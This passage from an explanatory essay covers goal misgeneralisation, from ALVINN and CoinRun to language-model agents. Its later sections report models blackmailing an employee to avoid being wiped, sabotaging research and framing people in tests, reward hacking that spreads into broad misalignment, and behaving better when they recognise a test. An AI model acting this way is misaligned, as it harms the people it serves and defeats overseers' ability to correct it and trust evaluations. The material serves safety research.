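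An agent can also create a situation missing from its training by doing well. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields, which destroy monsters that run into the agent. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered the world without monsters and did not have this problem. The policy's own actions caused the distribution shift, as they do when a learned driving system drifts out of its lane.

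Designers have to know which kinds of variety matter. Shah and colleagues point out that data sets for image classification, a much simpler task, often lack the variety needed to rule out spurious cues. Many conditions, such as the absence of a pandemic, may stay the same throughout training without anyone thinking to vary them.

### Choosing levels by regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to automatically find "distinguishing" levels, where an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the true goal. If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to go to the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

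Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α from its average reward. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if α is no larger than the training's margin of error, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and fails when most levels are distinguishing. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Pomerleau made a similar point about rare bridges.

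Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Another part of the training program, called the adversary, selects levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. A policy that always sends the mouse to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary supplies more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The aim is to make the policy's worst regret as small as possible, which is called minimax regret. A policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were at first.

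They tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to avoid the wrong goal:

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

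The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 percent of distinguishing levels, and some with less. The most advanced method also made small random edits to high-regret levels to produce more like them. When it could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it worked in all three tasks even if only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

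A program can usually only estimate the best possible reward on a level, for example from the highest reward any earlier policy got there. In the keys-and-chests task, the training levels had many chests and few keys, while the distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests. Agents rarely got a high reward on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the program underestimated both the best possible reward there and the regret. The most advanced method then did worse than ordinary training.

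The adversary also cannot select levels that never occur, so when there were no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its random edits could create some. Pomerleau's structured noise was such an edit. Turning the dark grass bright produced an image in which steering by the grass and steering by the lane lines gave different results. He chose his edits from his own knowledge of roads, whereas an adversary could search for them if its simulator could produce barriers.

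The method also needs a reward that is correct in rare situations, and designers may get it wrong there.

### When two goals call for the same actions

Expert correction, as in DAgger, can remove a wrong goal if the agent reaches a situation where that goal leads to a wrong action. If the coin has moved and the agent runs past it, an expert would tell the agent to turn back. But if the coin is always at the end, the expert would also run to the end, so it would have nothing to correct.

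Let π_R be a policy that pursues the intended goal and π_R′ one that pursues the proxy, and suppose they choose the same action in every situation s that training visits. If a(s) is the expert's answer and ℓ measures disagreement with it, then

Σ ℓ(π_R(s), a(s)) = Σ ℓ(π_R′(s), a(s))

for any choice of ℓ. Another round of DAgger does not help. Because the two policies act alike, they reach the same situations, and each new example adds the same amount to both sides. Rewards cannot separate them either, since the same actions earn the same reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals that fit an agent's actions in every situation visited during training the "training-compatible goal set". Which of these goals the agent learns depends on other things, such as the design of the network and its random starting weights.

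Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score by adding up weights for its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The customer dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. But weights of +1, −5 and +2, which favour expensive night flights, also predict every past choice. One of those choices was between these three flights:

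| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with the customer's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Third | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the chosen flight first because it was the only one without a stop. Suppose the program must now choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one costing 4 and a night one costing 9. The customer's weights score them −4 and −12, so the customer would take the cheaper daytime flight. The learned weights score them 4 and 11, so the program books the night flight.

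In the table, the two sets of weights rank different flights second, so a full ranking from the customer would have ruled out the learned weights without any new flights. An expert who names only the best action doesn't provide this information, but a teacher that gives a probability for every possible action, as in on-policy distillation, might.

Otherwise, someone has to find a situation where the goals require different behavior. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without giving it any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of the test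 levels, up from 59.13 percent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42 percent. The person's single choice helped, but only because the algorithm had access to levels where the coin was not at the end.

### Does "goal" add anything to "spurious cue"?

A sceptic could describe all these failures without mentioning goals. The CoinRun agent's actions depended on the layout of the level and not on the coin, much as ALVINN's steering depended on the grass. Shah and colleagues invite this objection by applying their term to image classifiers. They say that a network that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture has the goal of detecting snow. Used this broadly, "goal" means little more than "the feature that determines the output".

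The CoinRun agent's goal is also hard to identify, because no single goal described both the actor and the critic used in its training. The actor chooses actions, and the connected critic estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

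But the same experiment shows that describing an agent's goal can help predict where it will end up, which a list of features that affect its output does not do by itself. "Go to the wall" and "keep moving right" fitted the agent's earlier behaviour equally well but predicted different actions at a passable wall, so the researchers could test one against the other.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such predictions on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. For each agent, they assigned every object a score so that

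probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

These scores, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, so this is good evidence that they had something like stable preferences, at least in simple mazes. Many of the agents trained on two objects still favoured features of the first.

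The results also support part of the sceptic's case, because the preferences depended on particular features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Features seem to explain which goal an agent acquires, and knowing that goal helps predict what the agent will do.

The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the agent's measure of success is wrong, better predictions could make things worse by helping it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Better road detectors would probably have made ALVINN's ditch network weave less, whereas better jumping would only get the CoinRun agent past the coin more reliably.

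## 2025–2026: Whether the driving lessons hold for language-model agents

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published tests in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one fictional scenario, a model handled a company's email while pursuing a goal set out in its instructions. It learned from the messages that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the employee canceled the wipe. The models found the relevant messages and worked out how to use them, so incompetence does not explain their behavior. The CoinRun agents were similarly capable of getting past the obstacles on their way to the wrong place.

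### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Almost all of that training used chat conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. They first tried to fill the gap directly by generating thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the model behaved well.

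The table shows roughly how often the model misbehaved after this and other kinds of training. Each figure is an average over three tests in which the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
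| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Every transcript in the first training set showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test, but training on them reduced the rate of wrong actions only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers then produced transcripts with more ethical reasoning by adding instructions, such as a request to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new transcripts the model took the same actions but also explained them, and training on these reduced the rate to 3 percent.

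In the advice data, which looked much less like the tests, a user faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice, without tools. Training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, ahead of both models trained on test-like cases. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like cases. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

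Pomerleau's ditch network had a similar weakness, since more practice in one direction along the dirt road would not have prepared it for the return journey. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that after a model is trained on cases like those in a test, the test no longer reveals the wider fault, which may remain.

The success of the advice data depended heavily on the content of its explanations rather than its form, although the researchers do not fully understand why. A program wrote a first answer to each user, and Claude then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. A model trained on the answers without this rewriting misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely less than with no added training.

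Varying the training exercises also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to chat exercises that did not require tools. Training on a mixture that included these exercises reduced misbehaviour in the tests faster than training on the plain ones, a small but significant effect.

These methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

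### A narrow fault that spreads

ALVINN only steered, so its reliance on grass could impair only its steering. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it to misbehave in one can affect the others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley's team discovered this in 2025. The team fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

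Two comparisons helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the fault. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it in ordinary tests if the user in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. The team suggested that when there was an innocent reason for the code, the model did not need to learn a malicious character.

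In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a similar spread in a realistic training process. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a training program checks the work, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. Dubiński and colleagues summarise what happened when Anthropic tried to limit the spread:

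- **Safety training on chats.** Misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the instructions told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to do it, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The first result matches Kutasov and colleagues' finding that safety training on chats does not reliably carry over to agents. Anthropic's explanation for the second result is that models have already learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks that association.

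Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such remedies remove the fault or hide it. They asked their models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and repeated the questions with a cue from the harmful training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For models trained on poisonous fish recipes, it was a mention of fishing or the sea.

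| Training | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1%, with a teaching cue |

The first three rows are for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the last for its GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost no effect in the teaching experiment, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

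From the harmless data, the models learned when to behave well, but some of the harmful behaviour remained. This resembles ALVINN's reliance on a strip of grass to steer, although these models failed when their cue returned rather than when it disappeared. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data would probably not think to ask about a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompts could also become cues for harmful behavior. After some models learned to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led them to give harmful answers, which the original model did not give under that prompt. These experiments used small-scale fine-tuning, mostly on text from other models. In a different task, training GPT-4.1 on its own text reduced harmful answers under the original instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 percent, although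 this approach did not help every model. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic's production training used both the model's own text and written reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

The fish-recipe model was as accurate as the original on a test of factual questions, so its harmful answers did not come from a general loss of ability. Those answers are weaker evidence of a wrong goal, because bad advice on many unrelated subjects need not serve a single goal, and the tests did not check whether the model would pursue one over many steps.

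### Patterns left by the people who made the data

The program that prepared ALVINN's training examples accidentally introduced the image smear. Language models face the same risk because developers combine fine-tuning examples from many separate collections, each with its own patterns of wording and layout. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for failures that such patterns might cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The arithmetic was right, but something in the question had triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

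Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a model whose developers had published all its training data, to trace faults like this to their source. About 250 of the 940,000 training examples corrected a false assumption, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. These were enough to teach Tülu 3 to reject true statements in the same form, and it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

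The researchers confirmed the cause by retraining the model. The fault became less common when they removed some of the false-assumption examples, and also when they added questions with true assumptions. The model still rejected more than 90 percent of false assumptions. Pomerleau had argued that a few examples of bridges would not have fixed ALVINN's reliance on grass, but these researchers knew which pattern to balance and could write as many counterexamples as they needed.

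Another accidental cue made the model worse at mathematics. One collection of problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many of its answers called a Python program for algebra, which Tülu 3 could not run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model called the program 50 percent more often, made up the results and got more answers wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers, had not removed this behavior.

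Both faults are examples of shortcut learning, and neither appears to come from a wrong goal. With LaTeX, the model became less accurate, but nothing suggests that it was pursuing another task. In the lightning-rod case, it applied a useful response to the wrong question. That case also shows that a shortcut can prevent a model from using an ability it has.

### When the cue is the test itself

A language-model agent could similarly learn to use signs that a situation is artificial as a cue. If developers reward good behaviour only in invented dilemmas, with implausibly convenient evidence and a forbidden option in plain view, those signs accompany every reward, as the smear accompanied every corrected steering direction. The signs may be missing in real use.

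Language models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

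The ratings were also influenced by a spurious cue, which model had written the transcript. In a comparison of six models, all six on average rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by the other five. The writer's identity accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, mainly through writing style. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this, because otherwise a model that was partly recognising style could appear good at recognising tests.

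Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Such an alteration can have side effects, so the 8 percent figure does not measure how often the model misbehaves in real use, but it is good evidence that zero was an underestimate.

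Sonnet 4.5 was also the model that Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test. According to Li and colleagues, the share of tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. If the model had learned the cue from invented dilemmas, that would explain the rise, but other parts of the training could also have caused it. Nobody has reported checking this by training the same model without those dilemmas.

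Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But a model might also behave worse in a test because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work that changed models' recognition of tests and found that the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied by model.

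In these cases the model behaves well under some conditions, so incompetence is a poor explanation. It is harder to tell whether the model has a goal, such as passing the test, or has learned different habits for different-looking situations, because either would produce good behaviour in the test and worse behaviour elsewhere.

One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared ordinary tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with simulations of its everyday use. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in ordinary tests were generally much further off. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of another model took a similar approach and found that it mentioned being tested about as often in most of their safety tests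 as in real conversations. The exception was tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

The developers of Beam caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. Counting how often models mention being tested may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

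### An ability that depends on a label

The studies so far had to infer why a model behaved differently in two settings. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model for which they knew the reason. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B. Bob did the reverse. Before any further training, the model chose each character about half the time.

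The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labelled B.

A simplified model of the training shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability of choosing character i, rᵢ that character's average reward in training, and r̄ the average reward over all the characters. Each probability depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, and training changes the score at the rate

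wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

If Alice is right 60 percent of the time on questions labelled A and Bob always refuses them, r̄ starts at 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Bob's good answers to questions labelled B have no effect, because training never includes that label.

Suppose a third character, Carol, answered correctly under both labels. The designers would want Carol, but on questions labelled A she would earn the same reward as Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two characters tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the higher probability extends its lead, so the outcome depends on what the model had learned beforehand. With starting probabilities of 0.4 for Alice, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for Carol, Alice's score would rise twice as fast as Carol's.

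The model could still work out the correct answers when its accuracy fell. In a variant of the experiment, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, which requires identifying the correct one, and the same pattern appeared. The experiment shows that training can switch off an ability in one setting while improving it in another. But refusing a question or shifting a letter is hardly pursuing a goal, and Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to look much like the experiment.

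In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. DAgger would have the same difficulty with such a model, because each round would improve it only on tasks from the year that round had reached.

### Telling a model the goal in words

ALVINN's designer could teach it to follow the lane and ignore the grass only by changing its training images. Developers can also give a language model a written description of what they want, which might settle cases that the examples leave open.

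There is evidence that this helps. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, few of which resembled the tests. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different descriptions of how a model should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models could still end up with different values. In terms of the Alice and Carol example, the documents may have made the intended character more probable before the rewards took effect.

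ALVINN also started with random weights, so it had nothing sensible to fall back on when a road was unfamiliar. Kutasov and colleagues think that a language model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Such a fallback would help explain why language models can still write fluently when they fail, whereas ALVINN swerved. Developers can also try to improve it by adding better stories about AIs to the training text.

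A model can represent the right goal and still act on another. In the blackmail tests, models often wrote that their plan "could be considered blackmail" and then carried it out. Some of Anthropic's trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. In other runs, reinforcement learning improved a model's recall of the constitution without improving its answers to open questions about its values. Knowing the constitution was not sufficient, but it was useful, since across many experimental models, those that remembered it better tended to resort to blackmail less.

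The evidence supports the comparison with driving better for shortcuts than for compounding error. Murray and colleagues studied only single replies, and Dubiński and colleagues mostly asked single questions. The blackmail tests gave the model tools, but the published rates measure how often it misbehaved, not how one mistake led to the next. An agent that works for hours must later deal with the files it changed and the messages it sent, as ALVINN had to deal with the position its own steering had put it in.
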